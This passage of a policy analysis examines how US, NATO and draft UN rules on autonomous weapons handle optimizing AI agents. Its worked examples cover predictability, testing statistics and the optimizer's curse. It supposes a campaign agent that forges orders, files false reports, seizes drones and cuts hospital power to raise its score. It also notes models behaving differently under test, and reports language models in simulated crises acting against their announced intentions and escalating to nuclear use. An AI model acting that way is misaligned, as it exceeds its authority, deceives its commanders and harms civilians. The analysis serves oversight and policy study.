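The directive's glossary defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and not as "never engaging targets", so the directive does not demand the fewest possible mistakes either. This is sensible, since a weapon that never fires makes no mistakes but is useless. But it means that somebody must weigh wrong strikes against successful ones, and in an optimizing weapon the score partly determines that trade-off.

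### Two swarms with the same limits

Suppose the swarm's sensors find 20 objects, or tracks, that may be howitzers. The software estimates that ten of the tracks each have a 97% chance of being a valid target and the other ten each have a 60% chance. Assume these estimates are accurate and each of the 20 munitions destroys whatever it dives at. The software adds 1 to the score for each valid target hit, subtracts *c* for each wrong one, and adds nothing for an unused munition.

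If *p* is the chance that a track is valid, attacking it changes the score on average by

*p* − *c*(1 − *p*).

This is positive when *p* > *c*/(1 + *c*), so a maximizer attacks every track above that threshold. Here *c* is the penalty for a mistake, measured in valid hits.

| | *c* = 19 | *c* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for attack | 95% | 50% |
| Tracks attacked | 10 | 20 |
| Valid hits, on average | 9.7 | 15.7 |
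| Wrong hits, on average | 0.3 | 4.3 |
| Inside the box and the 90 minutes | Yes | Yes |

Lowering the penalty for a wrong hit from 19 to 1 adds six valid hits and four wrong ones. A wrong hit may only waste a munition on a decoy, or it may kill the driver of a civilian lorry. Both versions of the weapon are maximizers with the same statement of use, the same target class and the same 20 munitions. Both also meet the time-and-area clause, so the clause cannot be used to tell them apart.

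Paragraph 4.1.c(3) gives officials grounds to question the value of *c*. It had no counterpart in the 2012 directive, and it applies to weapons that need senior review, before formal development begins. Officials must verify that a weapon's design and concept of employment together account for "risks to non-targets, consistent with commander and operator intent". As an example of what they should examine, the paragraph gives the weapon's "target selection and engagement logic", which includes the value of *c*. An official could ask the developer why the penalty for destroying a wrong object is no larger than the reward for destroying one howitzer.

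The paragraph does not specify how much weight the risk must have. Even with *c* = 1, wrong hits lower the score, and a lenient official might accept that as accounting for the risk. Intent also matters under the standard, so the result may depend on whether commanders would tolerate four wrong strikes in 20. Because officials assess the design together with the concept of employment, a developer could leave *c* at 1 and restrict the swarm to desert with no civilians, which would reduce the danger without changing what the weapon maximizes.

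Other rules also give officials grounds to object. The glossary's phrase "acceptable levels" applies to wrong hits, and the directive requires users to obey the law of war, which obliges attackers to take feasible steps to verify their targets. Neither rule sets a percentage. Here, 4.1.c(3) is more useful because it connects the weapon's targeting logic with the people and objects the weapon should not hit.

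To apply it properly, officials need to know the value of *c* or the threshold itself. With these 20 tracks, any *c* between 1.5 and about 32 leads to the same ten attacks, so officials could not tell from this one mission which value the developer chose. If the doubtful tracks had an 80% chance of being valid, a swarm with *c* = 3 would attack all 20, while one with *c* = 19 would still attack ten. With *c* above about 32, the swarm would attack none of the original tracks, and the glossary makes clear that the directive does not require that much caution.

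### Limiting a use and limiting an objective

Raising *c* limits the swarm's objective, whereas most of the requirements in the three texts limit its use. Paragraph H of the Declaration, on explicit, well-defined uses, is an example. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons who helped develop the Declaration, and Chris Jenks, an Army law-of-war adviser, explain its purpose in a commentary for the Lieber Institute. The less well-defined the use, they write, the greater the chance of functions or outcomes that nobody intended. This is a good reason to define uses, but it does not help with the two swarms, whose use is equally well-defined. The additional wrong hits result from the score, and narrowing the use to one model of howitzer would not change *c*.

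Neither the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* nor NATO's principles limit the time, area, targets or number of engagements, although proposals in UN talks on autonomous weapons do. NATO calls for well-defined use cases and for ways to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour. An ally could write area and time limits into a use case, but nothing requires it to, and the same is true of states that endorse the Declaration. A state that fielded the swarm with *c* = 1 might have to defend it under international law or under the commitment to avoid unintended consequences, but it would not have broken any rule on the operation's size.

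NATO's separate text on autonomous systems does not add such a rule either. It applies the six principles to these systems and, for lethal autonomous weapons, commits NATO to align with guiding principles that the parties to a UN convention on conventional weapons endorsed in 2019. One of its stated goals is for allies to be able to jointly deploy "systems of systems". That phrase suggests something closer to the campaign agent's network of drones, jammers and missiles than to a single weapon with a fixed area.

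The presidential memorandum that ordered the directive's update requires the new version to be consistent with a policy that AI be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Officials must then review the directive every year. The memorandum defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues "a given set of objectives". Both swarms meet this definition because each pursues the objective its developers gave it. A campaign agent could meet it too, since the definition does not restrict which objectives people may give a system or require those objectives to have an end.

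### Whether a weapon must ever have done enough

The directive does not require a weapon to stop once it has achieved a set result, such as destroying a certain number of vehicles. Under the time-and-area clause, a weapon must break off when it cannot finish within its limits, but not when it has already achieved the purpose of the attack. Changes to the intended missions and target sets trigger a new senior review, though the list of triggers does not mention quantities. Operators must have clear procedures for deactivating the weapon's functions, which let a person end an attack early but do not make the weapon stop on its own.

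Such a point would make a considerable difference to the swarm. Suppose a commander needs six howitzers destroyed so that troops can cross a river safely. The munitions attack one at a time, starting with the most certain tracks, and the swarm can tell what each of them has hit. On average, the swarm would need about 6.2 attacks (6/0.97), make about 0.2 wrong hits and leave about 14 munitions unused. The result is the same for *c* = 1 and *c* = 19, since neither version would normally reach the doubtful tracks.

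Too high a number can have the opposite effect. If the commander asks for 12 howitzers, the swarm with *c* = 1 would use up the good tracks and then attack about four doubtful ones to make up the shortfall, making about 1.8 wrong hits in all. The swarm with *c* = 19 would stop after ten attacks, on average about two howitzers short. Reviewers therefore have reason to require both a stopping result and a high penalty for mistakes. Paragraph 4.1.c(3) gives them a basis for requiring the penalty, but the directive has no corresponding paragraph for the stopping result.

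### Can the commander's intent supply the end?

A defender of the directive could reply that the commander's intent already sets a result at which the weapon must stop. In American military doctrine, a statement of intent normally gives the purpose of an operation and its desired end state, the situation that should exist when the operation is over. If engagements must be consistent with the commander's intentions, a weapon that keeps attacking after the end state is reached violates the clause. The "operational constraints" in the clause could also include a number of vehicles. On this view, the drafters were right to leave the number out, because any figure would be wrong for most operations.

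This argument works when the commander's intent includes a number or a condition that the weapon can detect. The commander at the river crossing intends to destroy six howitzers, so six can be an operational constraint, and a swarm that cannot keep count would have to break off or obtain further input. But this stopping point comes from the commander. The directive requires the weapon to act consistently with the commander's intention, but does not require that intention to include a stopping point. Another commander may want the swarm to destroy every howitzer it can find within the box and the 90 minutes, and a maximizer would then be doing what that commander intended.

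Limits on a single mission do little to restrict the total over repeated missions. Suppose a brigade launches the swarm every morning for 30 days and it finds the same mix of tracks each time. Over the month, it would average 291 valid hits and 9 wrong ones with *c* = 19, and 471 valid hits and 129 wrong ones with *c* = 1. Every mission would stay within the box and the 90 minutes, since the limits start again with each launch.

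In reality the howitzers would become scarcer, which makes the lack of a stopping point more dangerous. If by the third week the swarm finds only two tracks with a 97% chance of being valid and 18 with a 55% chance, the version with *c* = 1 would still attack all 20, and on average about eight of those hits would be wrong. The version with *c* = 19 would attack just the two 97% tracks, with an average of 0.06 wrong hits.

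The commander can still end the series by deciding not to launch. Intent provides a real check here, because a commander who sees more hits on the wrong targets can conclude that the attacks are no longer worth it. But the check depends on a new decision for each launch. If a standing order has automatic launchers release another swarm whenever the last one finishes, the commander decides once, and the 90-minute limit only sets the interval between launches. The glossary's definitions favour treating each swarm's attack as a separate engagement, though an official could object that the series is one engagement with no end.

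The campaign agent can even decide whether to relaunch the swarm. If the commander's intent is simply to reduce the enemy's ability to fight, it sets no end state at which the agent should stop. The agent could launch the swarm every morning as one step among many, and each strike would still stay within its time and area limits.

A commander could improve the instruction by telling the agent to continue only until the enemy withdraws across the river. This would limit how long the agent operates, provided it can recognise a withdrawal, but not the means it uses. Until the enemy withdrew, a maximizer would favour any available step that made withdrawal more likely, including obtaining more drones.

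Reclassifying the agent as a weapon, in line with CSIS's proposal, would only partly help. If the agent then needed senior review, officials would have to check under 4.1.c(3) whether its way of choosing targets accounted for risks to non-targets. But the time-and-area clause would still apply to one engagement at a time, so it would not cover steps such as a false report of a retreat, which may enable dozens of strikes without being an engagement itself.

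## Where predictability is required, and what it means

No clause on time, area or targets stops the campaign agent from taking steps its users never thought of, but a requirement that people be able to foresee what an AI system will do might. Diplomats and lawyers have argued about the predictability of autonomous weapons for years, but the three policy texts deal with it only indirectly.

### The nearest wording in the three texts

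The words "predictable" and "predictability" do not appear in the 2023 directive, NATO's principles, NATO's revised 2024 strategy or the Political Declaration. The closest match in the Declaration, which AGORA's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023) reproduces in full, is "predictions", in a list of things that AI can do. A US fact sheet quoted by the Lieber Institute mentions avoiding "unpredictable and negative consequences", but the fact sheet is not part of what states endorsed.

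NATO and the Declaration refer instead to "unintended consequences", which AI systems or their users should be able to detect and avoid. Something can be unforeseen without being unintended. Suppose a commander wants the enemy's supply trucks stopped, and an agent stops them by sending the drivers forged orders to turn back. Nobody predicted the forged orders, but the commander got the intended result and may be satisfied with it.

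The Department of Defense's directive comes closer to requiring predictability. It requires sufficient confidence that weapons "function as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". Testers must also analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning behaviour that arises from the interaction of a system's parts rather than from any single part. For example, if each munition in the swarm flies towards places where others have found howitzers, all 20 might crowd into one corner of the box and leave the rest unsearched. The directive does not require weapons to be free of such behaviour.

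### Reliability and the June 2026 memorandum

All three texts do cover reliability, but that is different from predictability. Early in the Pacific war, American Mark 14 torpedoes ran about three metres deeper than set and often passed under the target. The fault made them unreliable, but once crews knew about it, they could predict the true depth and set the torpedoes shallower.

An AI agent can have the opposite combination. Suppose a planning agent has to stop at least 40 supply trucks a night and succeeds on 95 nights out of 100. It has eight plans that work equally well, and officers cannot tell which one it will choose. They can forecast success with 95% confidence, but would name the right plan only one night in eight. If one of the eight plans cuts the power to a hospital, and each night's choice is independent of the last, the chance that the agent uses that plan at least once in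 30 nights is

1 − (7/8)³⁰ ≈ 98%.

The agent's reliability is still 95%, because reliability counts only whether it stopped the trucks.

In its June 2026 memorandum, the White House defines the four qualities it requires of AI, and the campaign agent could have all of them.

| Quality | Meaning in the memorandum | How the campaign agent could have it |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Performs "as required, without failure, under given conditions" | It weakens the enemy in nearly every trial |
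| Robustness | Keeps up its performance in varied circumstances, even "outside intended operating conditions" | When the enemy blocks one plan, it finds another |
| Steerability | People can shape its internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives | It pursues the aim its commanders set |
| Controllability | People can monitor "the operation and outcomes" and correct them | Staff officers watch its orders and can step in |

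The list includes neither predictability nor any requirement that people understand why a system acts as it does. Controllability partly makes up for this, since officers who watch an agent operate may catch a bad step early. But they can correct only what they notice, and only after the agent has started to act.

The robustness definition may favour systems that are hard to predict. A simple weapon performs worse when conditions change, whereas an optimizing agent maintains its performance by switching to different means. The more kinds of disruption it can overcome, the harder it is for its users to predict what it will do. The definition also covers performance outside the intended conditions, while the defined-use clause requires testing only within the stated use. An agent could therefore meet the memorandum's definition of robustness in situations where nobody has tested its choice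 of means.

### The Red Cross and the UN drafts

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has made the best-known demand for predictability. In its May 2021 position, it recommended that states adopt new legally binding rules and rule out unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose effects people cannot "sufficiently understand, predict and explain" because of their design or the way forces use them. It also recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people. For all other autonomous weapons, it recommended limits on the types of target and on the duration, geographical scope and scale of use.

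The ICRC was concerned mainly with the effects of force. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. On this view, a commander has not predicted a weapon's effects if they can foresee that it will win the battle but not what it will hit along the way. Those effects include the results of steps that the campaign agent takes only as a means to its goal. If it cuts a power line to stop trains, for example, one effect is that a hospital on that line loses power.

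Similar ideas came up in talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A group of governmental experts (GGE) drafted possible rules for lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) between 2024 and 2026. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, records wording on which the group had reached provisional consensus. That wording would prohibit using such a weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires.

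To keep effects foreseeable, the draft adds that states should limit the scale of an operation, including "the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements" that a weapon can undertake alone. It leaves the number to each state. If a state capped the campaign agent at 50 strikes, an agent ordering 12 a day would reach the cap on the fifth day. The cap would stop the strikes without changing the agent's goal, and a maximizer would use its 50 strikes wherever they did the most damage.

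Two provisions in the draft text of the GGE on LAWS would fit the campaign agent better than the US directive does. The first describes an autonomous weapon as "a functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention in those tasks. Planning software and the missile battery it directs could together count as such a combination, even though it is unclear whether the software alone is a weapon. Under the second, states would ensure that a system cannot significantly modify its "mission parameters" without human intervention. If the agent's subtasks are mission parameters, it would need a person's approval to change them significantly, which would remove much of its freedom. If only the overall aim is a parameter, the agent could comply easily, because it has no need to change its aim.

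The December draft, like the directive, refers to what people can anticipate and does not use the word "predictable". A July 2026 draft did require predictability. According to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), paragraph 39(c) required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability in the "operation and functioning" of these weapons. The weapon's identification, selection and engagement functions also had to be adequately predictable. This goes further than a rule on effects, because people must foresee how the weapon selects what to attack.

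The ICRC regretted that the July draft no longer restricted targets to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, radars and warships. Other objects become lawful targets only through their use, purpose or location. The working paper gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while, which a weapon might strike after it has returned to civilian use. Restricting targets to objectives by nature would limit the campaign agent's means, ruling out many of its possible strikes, including most on bridges and power lines, whatever score the agent gave them.

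The *Washington Post* reported on 26 September that American and Russian diplomats had rewritten the text at the end of the group's last session. According to *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards' from UN* (Yu, 2026), they made most of the changes in the final 15 hours and deleted the requirement that weapons operate in a "predictable and reliable" manner. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), which covers the same *Post* story for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, adds that they also removed ethical considerations and human review of targets that AI had identified. The *Post* relied on three people with knowledge of the talks and on documents it had seen.

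The group adopted the revised report by consensus on 4 September. A week later the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented it at a meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. He said its safeguards rested on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and "anticipated effects" in different circumstances. Austria's delegate welcomed the agreement but complained of "important paragraphs deleted". On these accounts, the report kept the idea of anticipating effects but dropped the stronger demand for predictable operation.

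The United States' part in the deletions is a little surprising, because Tan notes that the directive contains provisions similar to several of those removed. There may be no contradiction, since a government can accept a standard as its own policy and still oppose making it international law. But the deletion, together with the omission from the June memorandum, makes it less likely that the updated directive will add the word "predictable".

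The parties to the convention had to decide what to do with the report. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed negotiations on binding rules. On 21 November, the parties agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). They did not decide whether it would be binding.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording weakened overnight. A text shown at about 2 a.m. would have had states "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the prohibitions, and by 3:30 neither was in the text. Løvold writes for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, and blames both powers, although most of the details concern Russia. Because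 the talks run by consensus, any one state can also block a predictability requirement in the new accord.

Existing law still applies in the meantime. According to the ICRC, the draft's rule on effects reflects the law of war's ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks. A commander who has no idea what an agent's strikes will hit may therefore already be breaking the law. But that ban covers only attacks, so it does not apply to the campaign agent's false reports or its requests for more drones.

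### Technical and operational predictability

Governments can disagree about predictability partly because the word has several meanings. Arthur Holland Michel distinguished them in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a September 2020 study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR).

*Technical predictability* is the extent to which a system performs a task as well as it did in testing, in earlier use or on its training data. It is similar to reliability, but also includes whether past results carry over to new conditions. An image classifier that recognises 98% of howitzers in a desert and 60% in a snow-covered forest is technically unpredictable if testers have tried it only in the desert.

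*Operational predictability* is the extent to which people can anticipate a system's individual actions in the field. Holland Michel argued that every autonomous system is operationally unpredictable to some degree, even when it works perfectly, because users send it into situations they cannot foresee in detail. The commander of the imagined swarm does not know which munition will dive first, since that depends on where the enemy has parked the howitzers. More testing could show how well the swarm's software works but not where the howitzers will be.

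*Understandability* is the extent to which a particular person can understand how a system works and why it does what it does. For example, an engineer with the swarm's source code may understand behavior that baffles the soldier who launched the swarm.

A system can have one of these qualities without the other. A crew might accurately predict that a missile seeker will lose its target over wet sand without knowing why. An engineer might understand every line of a planning program but be unable to predict its output without running it. The US directive requires some of each. Operators and commanders must understand "the functioning, capabilities, and limitations" of a weapon's autonomy, and the weapon must function as anticipated. But "as anticipated" does not specify who must anticipate the weapon's behavior, so an engineer's forecast might satisfy the requirement even if the officer who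 gives the order cannot make one.

### Why a strong optimizer's moves are hard to foresee

A capable optimizing agent's results can be much easier to predict than its actions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, illustrates this with chess. A casual player playing a top chess program can be almost certain of losing, but cannot predict the program's moves. Anyone who could always predict them would play at least as well as the program, by making those moves.

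Yudkowsky calls this state of knowledge "Vingean uncertainty", after the science-fiction author Vernor Vinge, who remarked that it is hard to write characters more intelligent than their author. As an agent becomes more capable than the people watching it, the people watching it become less sure of its next action and more sure that it will reach its goal.

Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence* shows that a spectator's confidence that the grandmaster Garry Kasparov will win comes from knowing what he wants and how good he is at getting it, not from partial knowledge of his moves. Suppose the spectator gives each possible move a well-calibrated probability, so that moves given a 20% chance occur 20% of the time. If a machine drew its moves at random from those probabilities, the spectator could predict its moves exactly as well as Kasparov's, but it would play much worse.

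The same reasoning applies to a military planner. Let *A* again be all the actions open to the agent, and let *K* be the smaller set that its human staff have thought of. If the agent estimates scores accurately and searches all of *A*, then

max E[*S* | *a*] over *A* ≥ max E[*S* | *a*] over *K*,

because everything in *K* is also in *A*. If the best plan known to the staff should stop 70 trucks, they can predict that the agent's plan will be expected to stop at least 70. They learn nothing about which plan it will be. With three plans in *K* and 5,000 in *A*, the agent's choice may well be one they have never considered, and the more options the agent can search, the better the guaranteed score and the smaller the share of options that anyone has examined.

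A chess program chooses from a fixed and complete list of legal moves. Its opponent cannot foresee its next move but can be certain that the move will be on that list. The campaign agent has no such list in war, so its unexpected actions are not limited to a known set.

Results are also harder to predict in war. A chess program's victory is predictable only because its opponent is much weaker, and two programs of equal strength usually draw. If the enemy had a similar agent, officers might be unable to predict either the campaign agent's steps or its success. Even against a weak enemy, officers could predict only that the agent would score well, and the score may not measure what the commander wants.

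### Two readings of "function as anticipated"

The directive's phrase "function as anticipated" can refer to results or to means. If it refers to results, a weapon meets the requirement when it achieves what people expected, however it does so. If it refers to means, people must also have foreseen what the weapon does to achieve that result.

Several features of the text suggest that predictability applies to a weapon's results rather than to each of its actions. The directive defines a failure as a loss of intended functionality or an inability "to perform as intended or designed", and an agent designed to find its own plans performs as designed when it finds a surprising one. Weapons must also function as anticipated "against adaptive adversaries", and a weapon whose every action is easy to foresee is easier for an enemy to counter. Before fielding, testers must show that people can reprogram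 a weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviours discovered later, which implies that testers are not expected to foresee everything.

Other features suggest that predictability applies to the means a system uses, not only to the outcome. Under paragraph 1.2.a(3)(a), a weapon's controls must be readily understandable to trained operators, "such as by clearly indicating" which actions operators need to perform and "which actions the system will perform". A display could hardly do this for an agent that had not yet devised its next subtask. The requirement to analyse unanticipated emergent behaviour supports the same reading, since it applies even if the mission succeeded. When a software update gives a weapon a new operating state, testers may also have to characterise its behaviour in that state, which is difficult unless they can describe the states a system may enter.

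The drafters probably did not have to choose between the two readings, because both lead to the same answer for most weapons that existed in 2012, when the phrase first appeared. The ship gun can destroy a missile only by firing at it, so anyone who anticipates the result has also anticipated the means. The readings give different answers when a system has many ways to reach the same result.

If a predictability requirement is read as covering a system's means, it might require people to foresee each step, or only the kinds of step the system may take.

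| What people can foresee | Ship gun | Swarm | Campaign agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The result | Yes | Roughly | Perhaps, against a weaker enemy |
| The kinds of step | Yes: track and fire | Yes: search, share positions, dive | No |
| Each step | Nearly | No | No |

Requiring people to foresee each step would exclude the swarm and probably most autonomous weapons, since commanders use them in places they cannot see. The directive bans no type of weapon, so a three-word phrase in it is unlikely to impose such a ban. It is more plausible that people must foresee the kinds of step. That reading would allow the swarm, and the phrase would still require more than good performance.

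On that reading, the campaign agent as described fails, because it sets its own subtasks, so its users cannot list the kinds of step it may take. If "as anticipated" refers only to results, the agent fails only if its results fall short of those anticipated. A developer who showed in realistic trials that the agent weakened the enemy about as much as predicted would then have a good case for approval, even if observers had never predicted its plans.

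The developer could also satisfy the stricter officials by changing the agent. If the agent could only schedule reconnaissance flights, assign jammers and propose targets from a fixed list, people could foresee the kinds of steps it might take. Like a narrower statement of use, this change would restrict the agent's means but not its objective.

### The comparison with human subordinates

An officer might object that armies have never been able to predict the means their own people use. A brigade commander who tells a captain to take a bridge by dawn usually does not know how the captain will do it. American doctrine encourages this through mission command, in which commanders give their intent and leave subordinates considerable freedom in carrying it out. General George Patton advised leaders to tell people what to do rather than how to do it, and to let people surprise them with their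 ingenuity. By this argument, armies that accept and even reward such surprises from a captain cannot reject an AI agent merely because its plans are surprising.

This is a good objection to any rule requiring people to foresee each step. It also somewhat weakens the idea that humans are the safer choice by default. Soldiers panic, disobey and commit atrocities, and a commander often learns of it too late. Developers can test an AI agent in thousands of simulated campaigns before it is used in a real one, and no army can test a captain in that many.

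But a commander can predict a good deal about the captain's means. The captain will probably attack with the company's own weapons, in ways familiar from its training and doctrine. The captain almost certainly will not forge a message from the president, shut down a city's water supply or seize another brigade's drones. Nobody has to write these exclusions into the order, because shared training, law, conscience and the fear of a court martial already rule them out.

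An AI agent may not share these unstated limits. Developers can train a language model to refuse many harmful actions, and it would probably avoid some of the cruder possibilities. But the commander would need evidence that the training holds in situations the agent's tests didn't cover, and when an unacceptable step would raise its score. Decades of experience with other officers provide some of that evidence for a captain. An army that replaces its models every few months cannot build up comparable experience with any of them.

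Scale also weakens the comparison. Suppose 30 brigades each have a human planner with a 1% chance of choosing an unacceptable step on any given night. If their mistakes are independent, the army can expect an average of 0.3 such steps a night, with at least one on about 26% of nights. If the brigades instead use copies of one agent with the same 1% rate, and the copies always err together because they respond to the same conditions, the average is still 0.3, but all 30 brigades take an unacceptable step at once on 1% of nights. Real copies would see different local conditions and would not always err together. Even so, a low error rate for a single agent does not show that an army using its copies is as safe as one using human planners with the same rate.

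Mission command supports the more moderate requirement. Orders that leave the method open normally still state what subordinates must and must not do, and a captain who wants to go beyond those limits is expected to ask. Commanders accept being surprised by the method because they have some assurance that subordinates will stay within the limits. An AI agent would meet the same standard if its users could foresee the kinds of steps it would take. The campaign agent has much more freedom than mission command gives a captain.

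## What testing can show about an agent that optimizes

A commander knows a captain from years of shared training, but would have to learn about an AI agent mostly from tests. All three policy texts call for testing. Section 3 of the directive is devoted to it and applies to every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, regardless of how the military buys the weapon. If officials treated the campaign agent as a weapon, it would have to complete the same testing steps as the ship gun.

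### Section 3 of the directive, step by step

Testing begins with verification, which checks whether developers built the system to its specification, and validation, which checks whether the system does what its users need. The Department of Defense asks testers to confirm that an AI system "is robust according to design requirements", so they judge it against the developer's requirements. If the requirements for a campaign agent mention only weakening the enemy, testers can complete this step without examining what else the agent does in pursuing that goal.

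The next step is realistic testing, both developmental and operational. Developmental tests take place while engineers are still changing the design. In operational tests, ordinary users run the system in conditions that resemble war. The tests must also confirm that developers can quickly reprogram the weapon's algorithms on new input data.

Testing continues after the initial operational trials. The military collects data from the system, which must be tested again after any further change to ensure that "critical safety features have not been degraded". The Declaration sets almost the same standard for AI that keeps learning in service, while NATO's clause is more general, calling for testing and assurance across the whole life cycle. The word "degraded" implies a comparison with the system's earlier condition, so a test for degradation will not detect that an agent never had a safeguard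 against, for example, cutting power to hospitals.

Section 3 then covers "operating states", which the glossary defines as "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system". It defines a state transition matrix as a matrix that describes the system's ability to move from one state to another. The ship gun might have five states: standby, searching, tracking, firing and fault. The matrix would show which of the 20 possible moves between these states the gun can make. The gun should not be able to move straight from standby to firing. When a software change creates a new state, testers have to characterise how the weapon behaves in it, and a change to the matrix "may require" a new operational test of the whole system. In both cases, the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation decides what testing to order.

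This method suits the gun because engineers can list its states. For the campaign agent, the definition is so broad that the developer can choose almost any list. One developer might name three states (planning, directing and paused), with six transitions between them. Testers could cover all six in an afternoon and learn almost nothing, because all the behavior that matters happens inside "directing". Another developer might treat every combination of subtasks as a separate state and would never finish the list.

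The rules on when to retest also leave a gap. The clauses on new states cover changes to the system, and those on monitoring cover changes to its design or environment. An agent can produce a new kind of plan when none of these has changed, including its software and the enemy's behavior. A strict official could treat each new kind of subtask as a new operating state, and the agent would then need retesting each time it produced one. More probably, officials would decide that nothing had changed.

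### What counts as a failure

Testers need a definition of failure before they can count failures. The glossary's definition includes even a "perceived" loss of intended functionality, and its list of causes includes jamming, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". If a swarm attacks plywood howitzers that the enemy has put out as decoys, the swarm has failed, even though the enemy caused the mistake.

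The duty to minimize failures is narrower, because it covers only unintended engagements and tolerates some of them for the sake of the mission. The directive sets no acceptable rate for them, but it makes an under secretary responsible for overseeing the setting of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability". It also requires test plans to meet a standard that matches the potential consequences of a mistake, so a weapon that might hit an airliner should face a stricter test than one that might hit an empty lorry.

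For the campaign agent, this leaves out every harmful step that involves no force, such as taking drones that another brigade needs. A test report could accurately record no unintended engagements even if the agent took many such steps in a simulated campaign. Testers would have to write their own definition of failure to catch these steps.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose they manage this, and the agent then gets through *n* trials without a failure. If the trials are independent and the chance of failure in each is *p*, the probability of a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* for which a clean record is still at least 5% likely is

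*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. To see what such bounds mean in service, suppose each trial is one night of operations and 30 brigades each run a copy of the agent every night for a year, for a total of 10,950 nights.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on failure rate | Failures in a year at that rate |
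|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 110 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 11 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The true failure rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but testers cannot tell from 300 clean trials whether an agent never fails or would fail about twice a week somewhere in the army. A single failure in the 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%, and testers would then need about 474 trials in total, with no second failure, to get back to 1%.

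Whether testers can run this many trials depends on the time and resources each one takes. At one live exercise a week, 300 would take almost six years. Simulated nights are much easier to run, and a computing centre may be able to handle 30,000 without much difficulty. The evidence for a low failure rate will therefore come almost entirely from simulation, and its reliability will be limited by the simulator's accuracy.

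The number of things to test grows much faster than the number of trials testers can run. A system with 50 operating states has 50 × 49 = 2,450 possible transitions between different states. Testers would need 735,000 trials to run 300 clean trials of each transition and show that each fails less than 1% of the time. An agent that chooses among ten actions at each of 20 steps can follow 10²⁰ paths, which a computer checking a million paths a second would need about three million years to cover.

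The last figure proves less than it seems to, because testers can sample the agent's paths instead of trying them all, just as pollsters sample voters. A random sample of 1,000 people describes a country of 300 million about as well as a city of one million, and 300 random trials support a bound of 1% whether the agent has a hundred possible paths or 10²⁰. But the trials must be a fair sample of the nights on which the army will use the agent, and a fair sample is much harder to get in war than in polling.

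### Conditions that nobody sampled

The rule of three bounds the failure rate only under the conditions from which the trials came. Suppose the trials represent 90% of the nights in a real campaign, and the other 10% involve something the testers left out, such as refugees on the supply roads. After 300 clean trials, the failure rate is probably below 1% on the ordinary nights, but on the others it could be anything. The overall rate could be as high as

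0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100% = 10.9%.

With 30,000 trials of the same kind, the figure falls only to 10.0%. Adding refugees to the simulation would help more than running another 29,700 trials without them.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) lists factors that a test might have to vary: weather, terrain, wildlife, bystanders, friendly units and enemy actions. It puts the possible conditions and scenarios for one system "in the range of billions to trillions of combinations". Most of these factors are external to the system. An agent that sets its own subtasks can also respond to each situation in many ways, which multiplies the number of possible cases to test.

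Optimization also makes the sampling harder because the agent picks the plan with the highest estimated score, and estimates contain errors. Suppose 1,000 plans would each really stop 40 supply trucks, and the simulator's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of five trucks. The plan with the highest estimate will appear to stop about 56 trucks but will actually stop 40. With only three plans, the highest estimate would be about 44, so the overestimate grows as the agent compares more plans. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. If testers grade the agent with the same simulator it used for planning, they will also record about 56.

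Some simulator mistakes are worse than random error because an optimizing agent can exploit them. If the designers forgot that drivers can take an old forest road, any plan that depends on nobody using that road will score too well, and a thorough search is likely to find such plans. A simple weapon would benefit from the mistake only by chance. Testers can reduce the problem by grading the agent on a second simulator with different mistakes and by trying the chosen plans in live exercises.

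Some models also show signs of recognising when they are being tested, in which case good behaviour in a trial is weaker evidence of good behaviour in the field.

### Language models in simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London shows how much test results can depend on a condition that testers might easily hold constant. He had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and privately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and Payne scored them on a scale where 450 marked tactical nuclear use and 1,000 marked all-out war. The models saw only descriptions of the actions, not the scores.

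A tester who had run only the nine games without an explicit deadline would have reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was passive. In those games, it was so restrained that it lost to every rival, and the median of its highest level in each game was 175, which is nuclear posturing. In the 12 games with a deadline, that median was 900. The model used tactical nuclear weapons in all 12 and won three-quarters of its matches against other models.

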